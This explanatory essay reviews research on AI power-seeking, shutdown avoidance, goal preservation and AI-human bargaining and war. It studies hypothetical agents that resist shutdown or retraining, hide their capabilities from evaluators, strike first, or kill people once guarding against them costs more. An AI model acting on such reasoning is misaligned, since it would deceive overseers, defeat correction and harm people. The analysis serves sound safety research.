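An agent stands at a fork where the left path leads to A and the right path gives a choice between B and C. It will stay wherever it settles, and it cares only about its long-run average reward. Three different rewards can be assigned to the three places in six ways, and the best reward is on the right in four of them. The general proof pairs each goal that favours going left with one that favours going right, made by swapping the rewards of A and B, so goals that favour going left can never be a majority. Turner and colleagues compare this to a vote.

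Shutdown is like the left path, because it leads to a single state that the agent can never leave. If an agent can settle in any of ten states and one of them is shutdown, shutdown is the best for only one in ten ways of distributing the rewards. In Pac-Man, a player who runs into a ghost gets the "game over" screen, while a player who turns away can still reach thousands of other final positions. Staying alive is therefore better for most goals, including those unrelated to the score.

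From this, Turner and colleagues conjecture that far-sighted optimal agents tend to accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment". They haven't proved this. Their model has only one agent, and they say they don't yet formally understand when seeking power means disempowering others. The theorem about shutdown also doesn't show what the agent would do to the person at the switch. The agent could bargain, plead or attack, and the model doesn't compare the disadvantages of these options.

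Even within the model, the more powerful state isn't always the one that most goals favour. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives an example in which going north leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and going north-east leads to one with a power of 2/3. But north is the best choice for only a third of goals, because it is a detour for the rest.

### Useful, pursued, and pursued to catastrophe

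Thorstad's distinction between finding power useful, pursuing it and pursuing it to catastrophe also applies to Turner and colleagues' theorems.

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) argues that an agent with several goals may not pursue survival even if survival is useful for one of them. For example, an AI might want to prove theorems and also to respect the wishes of the people it works for. It can prove more theorems if it stays on, but refusing to shut down would go against those wishes. To predict what it will do, we have to know all its goals and how much weight it gives each.

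An agent that pursues power may want only a modest amount. Hardly anyone wants to rule the world, and Thorstad thinks this is partly because most of us find the prospect unappealing, not just because we expect to fail. In Turner and colleagues' sense, an agent seeks power whenever it puts itself in a better position to achieve its goals, which might be to save the whales or drink green tea. Showing that an agent seeks power in this sense therefore doesn't show that it wants a lot of it.

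He also objects that the theorems support the wrong part of the argument. If an AI were already trying to take over, a tendency to avoid shutdown would be a good reason to doubt that we could just switch it off. But this tendency doesn't show that an AI would try to take over in the first place.

### Dreamland

In one objection, Thorstad changes the model by replacing the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can enter but never leave. Once inside, the agent can move from any state to any other, and each state consists of something harmless, such as counting sheep.

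Suppose there are nine other places where the agent could settle, and Dreamland has 91 states. By the same counting as before, the best reward is in Dreamland for 91 out of 100 ways of distributing the rewards, so most goals favour going in and staying there. If this prediction is sound, we can easily solve the problem of dangerous AI by telling it about Dreamland. If it isn't, presumably because a sophisticated agent would see little difference between counting one sheep and counting another, then the number of states doesn't predict what agents will do, and we can't infer that agents will avoid shutdown just because a diagram represents shutdown as a single state.

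The objection seems to rule out treating the count as a probability, because the person drawing the diagram decides how many states it has. Turner and colleagues acknowledge part of the problem, noting that AI designers try to choose good goals, so some ways of distributing the rewards are more likely than others.

Thorstad adds that an agent acts on the values it has, not on shuffled versions of them. Suppose a man values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. If the two numbers were swapped, he would rob her. If blackmail and murder are also options, three quarters of all the ways to shuffle his values give a crime the highest value, but he is no more dangerous than before.

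Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, two AI researchers, tried to bring such theorems closer to real systems by considering only goals that would have done well in training. But they assume that an agent is equally likely to learn any of these goals, which means that training doesn't constrain what the agent values in situations it has never met. Thorstad finds this implausible. He writes that someone who has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes will probably also leave an unattended albino snake alone. His reply relies on the system having learned the right general lesson. Whether it has depends on the particular system and how people train it, and neither side can settle that by counting goals.

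### What an agent with random goals would choose

The philosopher Dmitri Gallow also imagines an agent with randomly chosen desires, but he gets weaker results. When the agent faces a single choice between two options, its desires are as likely to favour one as the other. Over a series of choices, it tends somewhat to keep its desires and to prefer options that leave it more choices later. But he finds no such tendency towards survival. Clark quotes his conclusion that "we should not give better than even odds" to the agent promoting its own survival.

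Thorstad uses Gallow's work to question whether an agent that wants to keep its options open would therefore disempower people. An agent that got rid of humanity would have fewer others to interact with, and so might lose options. Preferring to have options also isn't the same as preferring to make them as secure as possible.

Tarsney is more sympathetic to the idea that agents want power. He says that one position gives an agent more power than another if it offers every gamble the other does and some more. An agent with random goals is then more likely than not to choose the more powerful position. Survival usually gives an agent more power in this sense, because a surviving agent could always do nothing, just as it would if it were dead. He and Gallow differ on this point. If doing nothing leads to exactly the same future as being destroyed, the agent loses nothing by surviving. But if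 the two futures differ in other ways, a random set of desires might favour the one without the agent.

Resources such as money and computing power may do even more, by improving the agent's chances of achieving its goal, whatever that goal is. Tarsney shows that, in that case, virtually any agent with random goals would choose the stronger position and would accept at least a small loss or risk to reach it. The size of the risk it would accept depends on its goal.

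But many positions can't be ranked by power. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one outcome, and the other three are then equally likely. In the other, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2, and each of the rest has a chance of 1/6. An agent that only wants to avoid one of the outcomes prefers the first position, because it can rule that outcome out, while in the second the outcome would still have a chance of 1/6. An agent that only wants one particular outcome prefers the second position, where that outcome has a chance of 1/2 instead of 1/3. So we can't say which position an agent would choose without knowing something about its goal.

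This matters less if an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome it likes, because nearly every expected utility maximiser would find such power attractive. Tarsney expects instrumental convergence to be much less informative about agents in a world with many strong parties, where grabbing power is risky and nobody can get close to absolute power.

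He also notes that power doesn't have to come at anybody's expense. If friends are ordering a pizza and each would accept any topping another suggested, each of them has absolute power over the pizza. Conflict starts when they want different toppings and won't give way.

### When we know the goal

If an agent maximises intelligence, we don't need to count the other goals it might have had, so several of the objections no longer apply. The example of the AI that respects people's wishes is irrelevant. The number of states in Dreamland doesn't matter either, because counting sheep doesn't increase intelligence.

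A better Dreamland might still work. If people offered the agent a sealed data centre with more computing power than it could expect to get outside, it would have a reason to move in, since confinement is bad for the agent only if it slows the agent's growth. People could make this offer to a weak agent, but not to one that expects to capture the output of the Sun.

An agent that pursues power still need not pursue it to the point of catastrophe. Whether this agent does so depends on how using force compares with making concessions or tolerating interference, not on scruples. While the agent still relies on people, a catastrophe for humanity would also set back its own growth.

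Being stopped also doesn't cost every version of the agent the same:

| Goal | Loss from permanent shutdown | Loss from being replaced by a more intelligent system |
|---|---|---|
| Own peak | Any higher level it would have reached | The same, unless it counts the new system as itself |
| Own total over time | Its intelligence in every later period | The same, unless it counts the new system as itself |
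| Line of successors | Everything, if the line ends | None, if the new system belongs to the line |
| World total | Its own contribution, minus whatever others do with its hardware | Usually none |
| Intelligence in use | The work it would have done | None, if it counts the new system's work |
| Fixed target | None, once it has reached the target | None, once it has reached the target |

An engineer who plans to replace an agent with a better model threatens the agent's goal if it values its own peak intelligence, but helps if it values the world's total intelligence. An agent with a fixed intelligence target might strongly resist shutdown until it reached the target, then have no objection.

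The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proved a theorem that suits this case better than Turner and colleagues' theorems, because it starts from what a particular agent prefers. The agent can make it more likely that somebody presses its shutdown button, make it less likely, or leave the button alone. Under six conditions, the agent will try to prevent the press if it prefers what it expects to happen when it stays on, and will try to cause the press if it prefers what it expects after shutdown. One condition is that the agent cares only about the results of interfering with the button, not about the interference itself.

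Thorstad replies with a story about his dog, who would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. An AI might similarly prefer to stay on, but prefer to shut down if somebody asks. It might respect the person's wishes, or it might take the request as evidence that something terrible will happen if it keeps running.

The appeal to respect fails because an intelligence-maximising agent has no respect for anyone. The appeal to evidence works only when the danger is to the agent's own growth. If an engineer shouts "stop" because the cooling system is about to fail, the agent has a good reason to stop. If the agent is about to flood a town, the engineer's shout tells it something about the town, but this affects its decision only if the flood would also hurt its growth.

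Thornley has also proposed a kind of agent that has no preference about being stopped, because it prefers one future to another only when both are the same length. Thorstad describes how Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained simple agents of this kind to collect coins on a grid. In his example, the game lasts two moves unless the agent presses a button that adds three more. An ordinary agent presses the button to collect more coins. One of Cullen's agents presses it about half the time, and collects as many coins as it can in the moves it has. Thorstad objects that this could waste any number of coins, since the agent would still press the button only about half the time if the longer game offered far more of them.

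An agent built on the same plan could still try to become as intelligent as possible in whatever time it had. It wouldn't be a full intelligence maximiser, because it would have no preference between a short life at level 20 and a long one at level 100. But it could pursue intelligence very competently without having a reason to prolong its life. Clark accepts that agents like this fall outside his argument.

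### Would it accept a different goal?

Changing the agent's goal is also interference, but this agent has less reason than most to resist it. The usual argument for resistance is that turning a paperclip maximiser into a paperclip hater would lead to fewer paperclips, so the maximiser has a reason to prevent the change. In a well-known thought experiment that illustrates the same point about people, Gandhi refuses a pill that would make him want to commit murder, because he doesn't want anyone to be murdered.

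In his essay *Will-to-Think*, Nick Land changes the pill so that it would make Gandhi vastly more intelligent, but might also change his values in ways he can't foresee without taking it. Land thinks Gandhi must either take the pill or refuse it to protect the values he has now. The choice depends on whether "there is anything we trust above intelligence", and Land argues that answering yes is self-defeating and that nobody could maintain that position for long.

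Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes about decision theory, replied that Gandhi had more than two options. He could look for other ways to become more intelligent and pick the one least likely to disturb his values. He could also work out first what it would mean to preserve them, or how to tell good philosophical thinking from bad. Wei Dai answered the objection that so much thinking would change Gandhi's values anyway by pointing out that some people think hard about ethics and decide to keep the values they started with.

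The reply seems right about Gandhi, who has values other than intelligence to protect. An intelligence-maximising agent would treat the pill like any other gamble. Suppose the agent values the highest intelligence it will itself reach, and expects to reach level 1,000 without the pill. With the pill, it has an even chance of keeping its goal and reaching 1,800, or of acquiring another goal and stopping at 600. It would still reach 600 because intelligence is useful for most goals, but only up to a point. The average is 1,200, so the agent takes the pill, provided it counts the mind with the new goal as itself.

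A paperclip maximiser that makes one paperclip for each level it reaches would turn down the same pill. If it took the pill, it would make 1,800 paperclips if it kept its goal and none if it didn't, an average of 900. If it refused, it would make 1,000. An agent with a different goal may still become very intelligent, but it is unlikely to make many paperclips.

Wei Dai's point still applies if a safer method exists. Suppose the agent could spend ten years studying its own design and then reach 1,800 without any risk to its goal. If the agent multiplies values by 0.95 for each year of delay, waiting is worth about 1,080 today, so it takes the pill. If it multiplies them by 0.99, waiting is worth about 1,630, so it waits.

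An agent that maximises intelligence would reject some changes that made it smarter. It would refuse a pill that took it straight from level 100 to level 200 but left it content to stay there, if it expected to reach 1,000 otherwise. It would also refuse to swap its measure of intelligence for one on which it already scored well, such as an IQ test, because it would gain nothing by its present measure.

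The agent would resist most of the changes people are likely to want to make to its goal. They might want it to care about human welfare as well, or to be satisfied with a fixed target, and either would probably slow it down. If the change meant stopping at 600 instead of 1,000, the agent would lose 400, and it would weigh using force against conceding, as it would with the off switch. But people could also compensate the agent for the change. If they added enough hardware to bring it to 1,100 under its new goal, it would have no reason to refuse, whereas Gandhi would refuse to become a murderer whatever he was offered.

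### The timing problem

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) make a more basic objection to the argument that agents protect their goals. In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, they deny that instrumental rationality requires an agent to keep its goals. It requires an agent to take suitable means to the goals it has. An agent that drops a goal no longer has it, so it doesn't violate this requirement by later failing to pursue that goal.

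In a LessWrong discussion of Southan and colleagues' *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, a critic adapted one of the paper's examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days. Unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose interest overnight and never finish. She paints all day, doesn't press the button, and wakes up with no wish to paint. On the paper's view, she has done nothing irrational, because she acted each day in line with the goals she had that day. The critic answers that her mistake was deciding not to press the button, because she still wanted a blue wall then and knew she wouldn't get one without pressing it.

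In reply to other critics, Southan said the paper claims only that it wouldn't be instrumentally irrational for AI systems to abandon their goals, not that they will. He argued that an agent can use its present goal to think about the future and still regard a failure as irrelevant if it will no longer have the goal when the failure happens.

Much of the dispute comes down to how an agent evaluates the future. Let $s_t$ be the state of the world at time $t$, $V_0$ the agent's present goal, and $V_t$ the goal it will have at time $t$. An agent could try to maximise either of these totals:

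$$\sum_t V_0(s_t) \qquad \text{or} \qquad \sum_t V_t(s_t)$$

An agent that maximises the total on the left judges the whole future by its present goal, so it has a reason to press Marian's button. Another participant in the discussion pointed out that an agent that maximises the total on the right would want to switch to a very easy goal. An intelligence maximiser of this sort could decide to want no more intelligence than a thermostat has, and be perfectly satisfied from then on. Southan doesn't attribute either formula to his agents, because he thinks dropping a goal needn't satisfy or dissatisfy anything.

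An intelligence-maximising agent, as defined at the start, ranks whole outcomes with one fixed utility function, as the total on the left does. It therefore still has a reason to resist a change that would lower its future intelligence, despite the timing problem. That reason comes from the definition, but a real system trained to become more capable might not evaluate its future this way. Southan found it plausible that AI systems will have preferences that lead them to protect their goals, as people often do, but he argued that we would have to learn this by studying those systems and couldn't deduce it from their rationality.

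## When conflict turns violent

An agent that wants what a rival holds, or expects the rival to switch it off, still has a reason not to fight, because fighting uses up resources and is risky. Besides seizing and trading, the agent can accept something from the rival in return for staying peaceful.

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) treats the central puzzle about war as why two sides fight when both know beforehand that they will lose something by it. They could instead agree on roughly the split that a war would lead to, and keep what the war would have destroyed. Fearon wrote about states, but his reasoning applies to any two rational parties, and several researchers have used it to think about AI.

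### Why a deal should exist

Suppose an agent and its rival both want a prize worth 100. The agent would win a fight with a probability of 0.8, and each side would lose 10 by fighting, whoever wins. The agent can expect 80 − 10 = 70 from a fight, and the rival 20 − 10 = 10. Any peaceful split that gives the agent between 70 and 90 leaves both better off than fighting would.

More generally, let $p$ be the agent's chance of winning, and let $c_A$ and $c_R$ be the costs of fighting for the agent and the rival, as fractions of the prize. Both sides then prefer peace if the agent's share $x$ satisfies

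$$p - c_A < x < p + c_R$$

The gap between the two limits is the sum of the two costs. A stronger agent can demand a larger share, but it still has no reason to fight for it. The result may be extortion that leaves the rival worse off than if the agent had never existed, but greed and strength alone don't explain why anyone would fight.

Fearon assumes that neither side likes to gamble, which may be true of an intelligence-maximising agent. Suppose its intelligence rises by one unit for each tenfold rise in resources. It owns 11 units of resources, and by using up 10 of them it can fight for a prize of 100 with an 80% chance of winning. It would end up with 101 units if it won and 1 if it lost. Its expected intelligence is the same as if it had about 40 units for certain, so it would accept a share of about 29 instead of fighting. An agent with a fixed target could be much less willing to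 compromise. If it needs all 100 units to reach its target, 90 may be no better to it than nothing.

### How deals fail

The two sides may disagree about who would win. Suppose the rival wrongly puts the agent's chance of winning at 0.5. It then expects 40 from a fight and will concede at most 60, while the agent won't accept less than 70. The agent could tell the rival the true odds, but a weaker agent would make the same claim, so the rival has little reason to believe it.

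An agent can also lose its advantage by proving that it would win. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked immediately. Japan knew more about both armies, but revealing its plan would have made winning harder. An agent that could disable a power grid through an unknown software flaw would have the same problem, because its rival would repair the flaw as soon as it saw the proof.

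Another possible obstacle is a prize that nobody can divide, such as a throne. Fearon doubts that this matters often, since the parties can usually add money or other issues to the deal. They can also draw lots, as Mafia bosses have done to allocate construction contracts. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) argues that indivisibility is never the real obstacle. If the agent and its rival draw lots with the same odds as a war, the agent can expect 80 and the rival 20, so each gains 10 by not fighting. But if the agent loses the draw, it can still start a war and expect 70, so the rival can't count on it to accept the result.

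This is a commitment problem, in which a deal would suit both sides but one of them would later have a reason to break it. Courts solve many such problems between people. The states Fearon describes have no court above them, and an agent might be too powerful for any court to control.

### Why growth makes the problem worse

Suppose the prize is worth 100 in each of two periods, and a war in the first period would settle who gets it in both. The agent has only a 0.3 chance of winning a war in the first period, but it is becoming more intelligent, and by the second period its chance will be 0.9. Each side still loses 10 by fighting.

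If the rival attacks now, its expected payoff is 0.7 × 200 − 10 = 130. If it keeps the peace, the agent can give it at most the whole of the first prize today, worth 100. In the second period, the rival would have only a 0.1 chance of winning, so it would expect to gain nothing from a fight and the agent could demand everything. Peace is therefore worth at most 100 to the rival, so it attacks.

War leaves both sides worse off, because they have 180 to share instead of 200. If the agent could guarantee the rival 35 in the second period on top of the first prize, the rival would get 135 and the agent 65, compared with 130 and 50 from war. But the rival knows that the agent will be strong enough by then to take the 35 back.

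If the agent's chance rises only to 0.5, the rival can expect 40 from fighting in the second period, so the agent has to leave it at least that much. Peace can then give the rival 140, so a deal is possible.

These figures assume that the agent takes everything it can in the second period, but Powell's test for when bargaining must fail doesn't rely on that assumption. If the agent has a 0.9 chance of winning, it could get 80 by fighting, so it would never settle for less, and the rival could never get more than 20. Even the best possible peace is then worth only 120 to the rival, so it still attacks. On this test, a deal is possible as long as the agent's chance of winning rises no higher than 0.8.

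Powell also analyses a dispute that goes on indefinitely. If both sides are very patient and the balance of power shifts just once, the declining side prefers to fight when

$$\Delta(1 - d) > d$$

where $\Delta$ is the rise in the other side's chance of winning and $d$ is the fraction of the prize that a war would destroy. If a war would destroy a fifth of the prize, a rise of more than 25 percentage points is enough. If it would destroy half, no rise is large enough. If it would destroy only 1%, a rise of little more than one point will do. Weapons that leave data centres and power stations intact would therefore make peace more fragile, not less.

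Fearon points out that a rising power can sometimes avoid an attack by giving up part of its new strength. In the old European balance of power, states that gained territory sometimes let others gain some too. An intelligence-maximising agent would find this unusually hard because it wants growth. If it held its chance of winning down to 0.5 in the example, it could get at most 70 from a deal, 20 more than from war. If holding back meant losing growth worth more than 20, it would rather fight.

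Intelligence is different from military strength, so the agent could accept limits on robots and weapons and keep improving its algorithms. The rival would then have to judge whether a much more intelligent agent could find a way around the limits.

### Striking first, waiting or hiding

In the two-period example, the rival wants to fight, while the agent would rather wait because its relative power is growing. This is nearly the reverse of the usual picture, in which a growing AI attacks people who would have left it alone. Fearon also stresses that the declining side may fight even if it doesn't expect to be attacked later, because it would dislike the peace it would have to accept.

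But an agent that expects an attack has a reason to strike first. Suppose striking first raises its chance of winning from 0.3 to 0.4, and so raises its expected payoff from 50 to 70. The rival can work this out too, so it also has a reason to attack sooner.

The agent can also be the side in decline. If people are about to build a stronger AI with a different goal, then by the same calculation the existing agent has a reason to attack while it still can.

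Even without any growth, an advantage to attacking first can make peace impossible to keep. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers who both prefer peace to a duel, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Suppose the agent and a rival are dividing 100 units of resources, and each would lose 10 units by fighting, whoever wins. The agent wins with a probability of 0.9 if it attacks first and 0.6 if the rival does. The agent then needs at least 80 units to keep the peace, but the rival will concede at most 70. No deal holds if the gap between the two probabilities (here 0.3) is larger than the combined losses from fighting as a share of the total (here 0.2).

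Dealing with each other repeatedly doesn't help the gunslingers keep the peace, because whoever is killed can't retaliate later. Fearon doubts that many wars start purely because of the advantage of attacking first. European leaders in 1914 had extreme views about that advantage, but they had lived in peace with the same weapons until then. He thinks such advantages mostly make other problems worse by leaving fewer deals that both sides would accept.

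*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) gives three reasons to doubt that states would attack one another to stop an AI project: policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, destroying a rival's AI programme might not be feasible, and a war against a nuclear-armed country over apparently harmless research is hard to imagine. The first reason will weaken if AI keeps improving, but the other two could remain. The two-period example leaves out both, since the rival in it has a good chance of winning and would lose little by fighting.

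A growing agent can also hide its growth. If the rival believes that the agent's chance will reach only 0.5, it expects at least 40 in the second period and will accept 90 in the first. The agent keeps 10 now and can demand 100 later. Its total of 110 is more than twice what it would expect from war.

In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, Mohseni (2026) proves a similar result about evaluations of AI systems. Suppose that people would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, that such AIs are not too common, and that an AI loses less by hiding its abilities than it can expect to gain from being allowed to continue. Then every highly capable AI hides its abilities, even if it means well. So catching an AI hiding its abilities wouldn't show that it was hostile. Mohseni recommends not basing the decision to halt an AI on its capability alone.

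### War between AI and humanity

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies Fearon's framework to AIs with roughly human-level power and goals that conflict with ours. He concludes that the usual reasons deals fail would be especially strong in this case.

Humans and AIs would probably disagree about the odds of winning because nobody has fought such a war before. Test scores are a poor measure of military strength, and nobody can work out an AI's plans by examining its internal workings. Biological weapons that kill people may have no effect on software. People may also be overconfident. Someone who thinks of AIs as docile tools will put humanity's chance of victory at 100% and see no need to bargain.

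Goldstein also expects power to shift quickly, because more computing and data improve AI, some abilities appear suddenly, and AIs may help improve themselves. He adds that the most obvious compromises would themselves shift power, since an AI becomes stronger if people let it improve itself and weaker if it accepts an off switch.

Fearon describes a similar problem between Finland and the Soviet Union in 1939. Stalin wanted a few tiny islands, and the Finns refused partly because they thought he would use them to press for more. But Fearon finds that such a dispute leads to war only if even the smallest possible concession causes a sudden jump in power. If the two sides can trade land in small enough pieces, they can keep adjusting the deal. An intelligence-maximising agent and its overseers might likewise agree on small increases in computing, each followed by new safeguards, though sudden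 jumps in ability would make that much harder.

Goldstein also asks how such a war would be fought. Human armies sometimes limit a war by sparing cities or not using gas, and each side expects the other to do the same. In his example, a limited war is worth 0.4 to each side and a total war 0.1. If only one side holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. With these figures, holding back is the better choice only if the other side is more likely than not to do so too. AIs may have no cities or civilians for humans to spare in return, and their data centres may be in the middle of human cities.

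His proposals include measuring AI capabilities better, limiting how fast they grow, and giving AIs a territory of their own, such as Antarctica. But better measurement could make conflict more likely. Powell notes that Britain became more willing to fight Hitler as his aims became clearer, so reducing uncertainty doesn't always help keep the peace. In the two-period example, the rival attacks because it accurately forecasts the agent's growth.

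In the online discussion of *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, one reader doubted that there would be a single human side and a single AI side. Goldstein replied that one AI, or several acting together, would only need enough power to compete with states. Another reader had always pictured AI doom as something like a hurricane, which nobody can negotiate with. Goldstein largely leaves that case aside because he thinks models of strategic conflict don't apply to cases like people stepping on ant-hills.

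### Legal rights as a way out

Salib and Goldstein describe the present legal position with a simple game. An AI can attack people or ignore them, and people have the same two options. An attack by people includes shutting the AI down or retraining it. The AI's payoff comes first:

| | People attack | People ignore |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| AI ignores | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

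In Salib and Goldstein's game, humans and the AI each do better by attacking, whatever the other does. Both therefore attack, and each gets 1,000 instead of the 3,000 they would get if neither attacked. Salib and Goldstein chose the numbers for illustration and accept that other games might fit. Their game doesn't let either side make an offer, but an offer of peace wouldn't help, because neither side could trust the other to keep it. Threatening the AI with punishment wouldn't help either, since it already expects people to shut it down.

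They consider giving AIs a right not to be deleted or reprogrammed. People would still make AIs work for them, but an AI that obeyed would get a payoff of 1,500 instead of nothing, which is more than the 1,000 it would get by fighting back. People would get 3,500. This peace depends on people continuing to exploit the AI, because if they left it alone, it would do better to attack and get 5,000.

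The arrangement is also fragile. If a one-sided attack is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no version of it works. People would have to give up more than 1,000 to make the AI obey, which would leave them with less than the 3,000 they get by ignoring it. They would also always be tempted to take the right away.

Salib and Goldstein therefore prefer giving AIs the rights to make contracts, hold property and sue for damages, which companies already have. A contract between people and AIs not to destroy each other would be worthless, because nobody would be left to sue. But people could give an AI computing time in exchange for a new drug, and a court could enforce that deal. Many small deals of this kind would make peace more valuable to both sides.

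Trade reduces the trust that peace requires but doesn't remove the need for it. If trade raised the value of peace in their game from 3,000 to 6,000 for each side, attacking a peaceful partner would no longer be worthwhile, but each side would still do better to attack if it expected an attack. Peace would be the better choice for a side that thought the other was more likely than not to keep it. If peace were worth 10,000, anything above a one-in-six chance would be enough.

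The proposal suits an intelligence-maximising agent while it still wants things that people can supply. Salib and Goldstein limit their argument to moderately powerful AIs and say that the strongest ones may not need anything from people. Mohseni adds that a law protecting people at that stage would still need enforcement. That would have to come from either another AI, whose concern for people would then matter, or a constraint inside the AI itself.

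### Agents that can bind themselves

An agent would have a reason to prove that it will keep a promise, if it could. In the two-period example, it gains 15 by binding itself to leave the rival 35 in the second period. An intelligence maximiser might rewrite part of its own goal to make the promise credible, if this led to more growth than a war would. The difficulty is giving the rival a way to verify that the agent has bound itself.

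AIs might find this easier with each other than with us. *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, a 2026 essay, describes two hypothetical AIs, Alice and Bob, that can each adopt a bargaining program and show it to the other. Alice's program might demand everything if it can prove that Bob's would eventually give in, and at least half otherwise. So she can make her demands depend on his program, whereas a person who has sworn never to back down can only hope that the other side hasn't sworn the same.

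But the power to commit is also a new source of conflict. If Alice binds herself to accept no less than 50% and Bob no less than 70%, they can't both be satisfied, and each then does whatever it planned to do if bargaining failed, which may be to fight. Alice might refuse to look at Bob's commitments, to show him that he can't influence her by making one, and Bob might do the same. The essay assumes that their commitments are fully credible and that neither has private information, but not that the two will settle on compatible demands.

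A reader suggested using graded punishments to make clashes less destructive. For example, if two AIs each demand 51%, each destroys a small part of what the other takes, and they end up with 47% each instead of going to war. Such rules help only if both sides adopt them in time. Current language models at least reason about commitment. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Claude did so explicitly in 85% of its simulated nuclear crises.

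*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how the United States could solve the same problem and promise not to trample its adversaries if AI gave it a decisive strategic advantage, a lead that nobody could resist. If adversaries were very confident that the United States would gain such a lead and abuse it, a credible promise would take technical breakthroughs and a lot of political effort. If they were merely worried, more modest reassurance might be enough to prevent a war. An intelligence-maximising agent would probably be in the harder position, because anyone who knew its goal would know that it would show restraint only when that served the goal.

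Mohseni advises building commitment devices early, while people can still halt the transition to more independent AI. An agent that has already surpassed us would have much more say over the terms, and it might later find a way around whatever was meant to enforce them.

### When one side has almost nothing to fear

Suppose an agent and people are dividing resources worth 100. The agent has a 0.99 chance of winning a war for all of them, and whoever wins, the agent would lose 0.1 from the fighting and people would lose 10. The agent can expect 98.9 from a war, so it won't accept less. People can expect a net loss of 9, so they would give up everything to avoid one. A peaceful deal is still possible, but it leaves people with at most 1.1, and perhaps with nothing.

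Peace is therefore no guarantee of a good outcome. Mohseni notes that bargaining secures for each side only what it would have if the bargaining failed. For people, that may be much less than they had before the AI existed. In his model, people have two kinds of leverage over an AI that doesn't care about them. It may depend on what they supply, or they may be able to damage it. Let $x_h$ be the share of resources that people need to be as well off as before, $1-\theta$ the fraction of the AI's output that depends on them, and $\gamma$ the fraction they could destroy. A deal can leave them no worse off only if

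$$x_h < (1 - \theta) + \gamma$$

If people need a tenth of all resources and the AI depends on them for 15% of its output, such a deal may be possible. Once the AI can do without them, a deal is possible only if they can destroy more than a tenth of its output. Being able to destroy 20 units is enough when the AI produces 100 but not when it produces 10,000.

Leverage may also belong to only a few people. If several groups can supply what the AI needs, they undercut one another, and each gets no more than it would have without a deal. A group that controlled the entire supply of chips could do well for much longer, but everyone else would depend on how that group treated them.

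When people have no leverage left, the agent has little reason to negotiate and may have little reason to attack. It could still harm them as a by-product, by building solar collectors over farmland or buying up the energy they need. Mohseni points out that people can lose land and energy this way without a war. He accepts that they would lose nothing if the AI could fully achieve its goals without touching what they have, but an agent that maximises intelligence without any upper limit could usually find a use for those resources.

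Deliberate killing is still possible, for a reason that Powell describes in another context. A state may prefer war to peace if defending itself forever would take more resources than removing the threat. Suppose an agent uses 1 unit of resources a year to guard against people, and values resources 5% less for each year of delay. Guarding forever is then equivalent to using 20 units now, so the agent would rather use 15 units now to make people harmless. This is true even if it doesn't expect people to defeat it, or even to attack.

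The agent could make people harmless without killing them, by destroying their weapons and chip factories. But if watching the survivors took even slightly more effort than killing them, an agent that valued only its own growth would have no reason to spare them once it had nothing left to learn from them.

### What comes from the goal and what from power

The two-period example could use the same numbers if the intelligence maximiser were replaced by a country that wanted farmland. In Fearon's account, states may fight even when they know each other's motives perfectly and want to avoid the costs of war. The outcome in the example depends on how fast power shifts, how much a war destroys, and whether anyone can enforce a promise.

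The agent's goal determines how much the two sides have to fight over and which losses the agent counts. For example, an agent that values the world's total intelligence counts people's deaths in a war as a loss in themselves, while one that values only its own intelligence does not. An agent with a fixed target can stop growing without giving up its goal once it has reached that target, so its promise not to become stronger is then easier to believe.

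The balance of power can change the outcome even if the agent's goal stays the same. If the agent's chance of winning remained at 0.3 in both periods, the rival could expect 60 from fighting in the second period and could get 160 in all from peace. The rival would then have no reason to attack, even though the agent was just as single-minded as before.

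## Whether competition produces agents of this kind

The orthogonality thesis gives no reason to expect an intelligence-maximising agent, but some people think competition would produce one even if nobody wanted it. They argue that if many AI systems compete for resources, the ones that put the most into becoming more intelligent will grow fastest and crowd out the rest. Only systems devoted to intelligence would then last, whatever goals their designers chose.

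### Nick Land's argument

Land made this case in a series of blog posts. He starts from Omohundro's drives, such as self-preservation and resource acquisition, which most people in the debate treat as means to some other end. In "Against Orthogonality", Land claims that these drives "exhaust the domain of real purposes". His evidence comes from evolution: "Nature has never generated a terminal value except through hypertrophy of an instrumental value." A terminal value is a final goal, and hypertrophy is overgrowth. Parental love, for example, presumably evolved because it helped parents' genes survive, but parents value their children for their own sake.

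Malcolm Pollack, a blogger who quotes both remarks in *Of Machines and Monkeys* (2017), finds the claim about evolution plausible. He objects to Land's further claim that looking for purposes outside nature is hopeless, calling it a statement of faith. He adds that if nature is all there is, he can choose any goal he likes, and might choose the happiness of human societies.

Evolution doesn't obviously support Land's conclusion. If love, music and chess all grew out of something that once helped people survive, then natural selection has turned means of survival into many different ends, which people often pursue at the expense of survival. Land still has to show that these other ends won't last.

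In "Stupid Monsters", Land argues that a superintelligence would examine its own values and stop being devoted to paperclips, just as evolution failed to make humans devoted to spreading their genes. In *Book Review: Xenosystems* (2024), a review of Land's collected posts, Jessica Taylor doubts that this rules out a paperclip maximiser. An agent that already thinks a great deal may not act very differently after thinking a little more. The human example is also weaker than it looks, because most people never had the goal of spreading their genes, so they didn't reason their way out of it.

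A reader of Taylor's review defends Land by comparing a thermostat, a mosquito, a rat, a chimpanzee and a human. The reader argues that curiosity and the drive to become more intelligent increase in that order, so a superintelligence should have even more of both. But every animal on the list got its curiosity from natural selection, so the comparison is weak evidence about a mind that people built for some other purpose.

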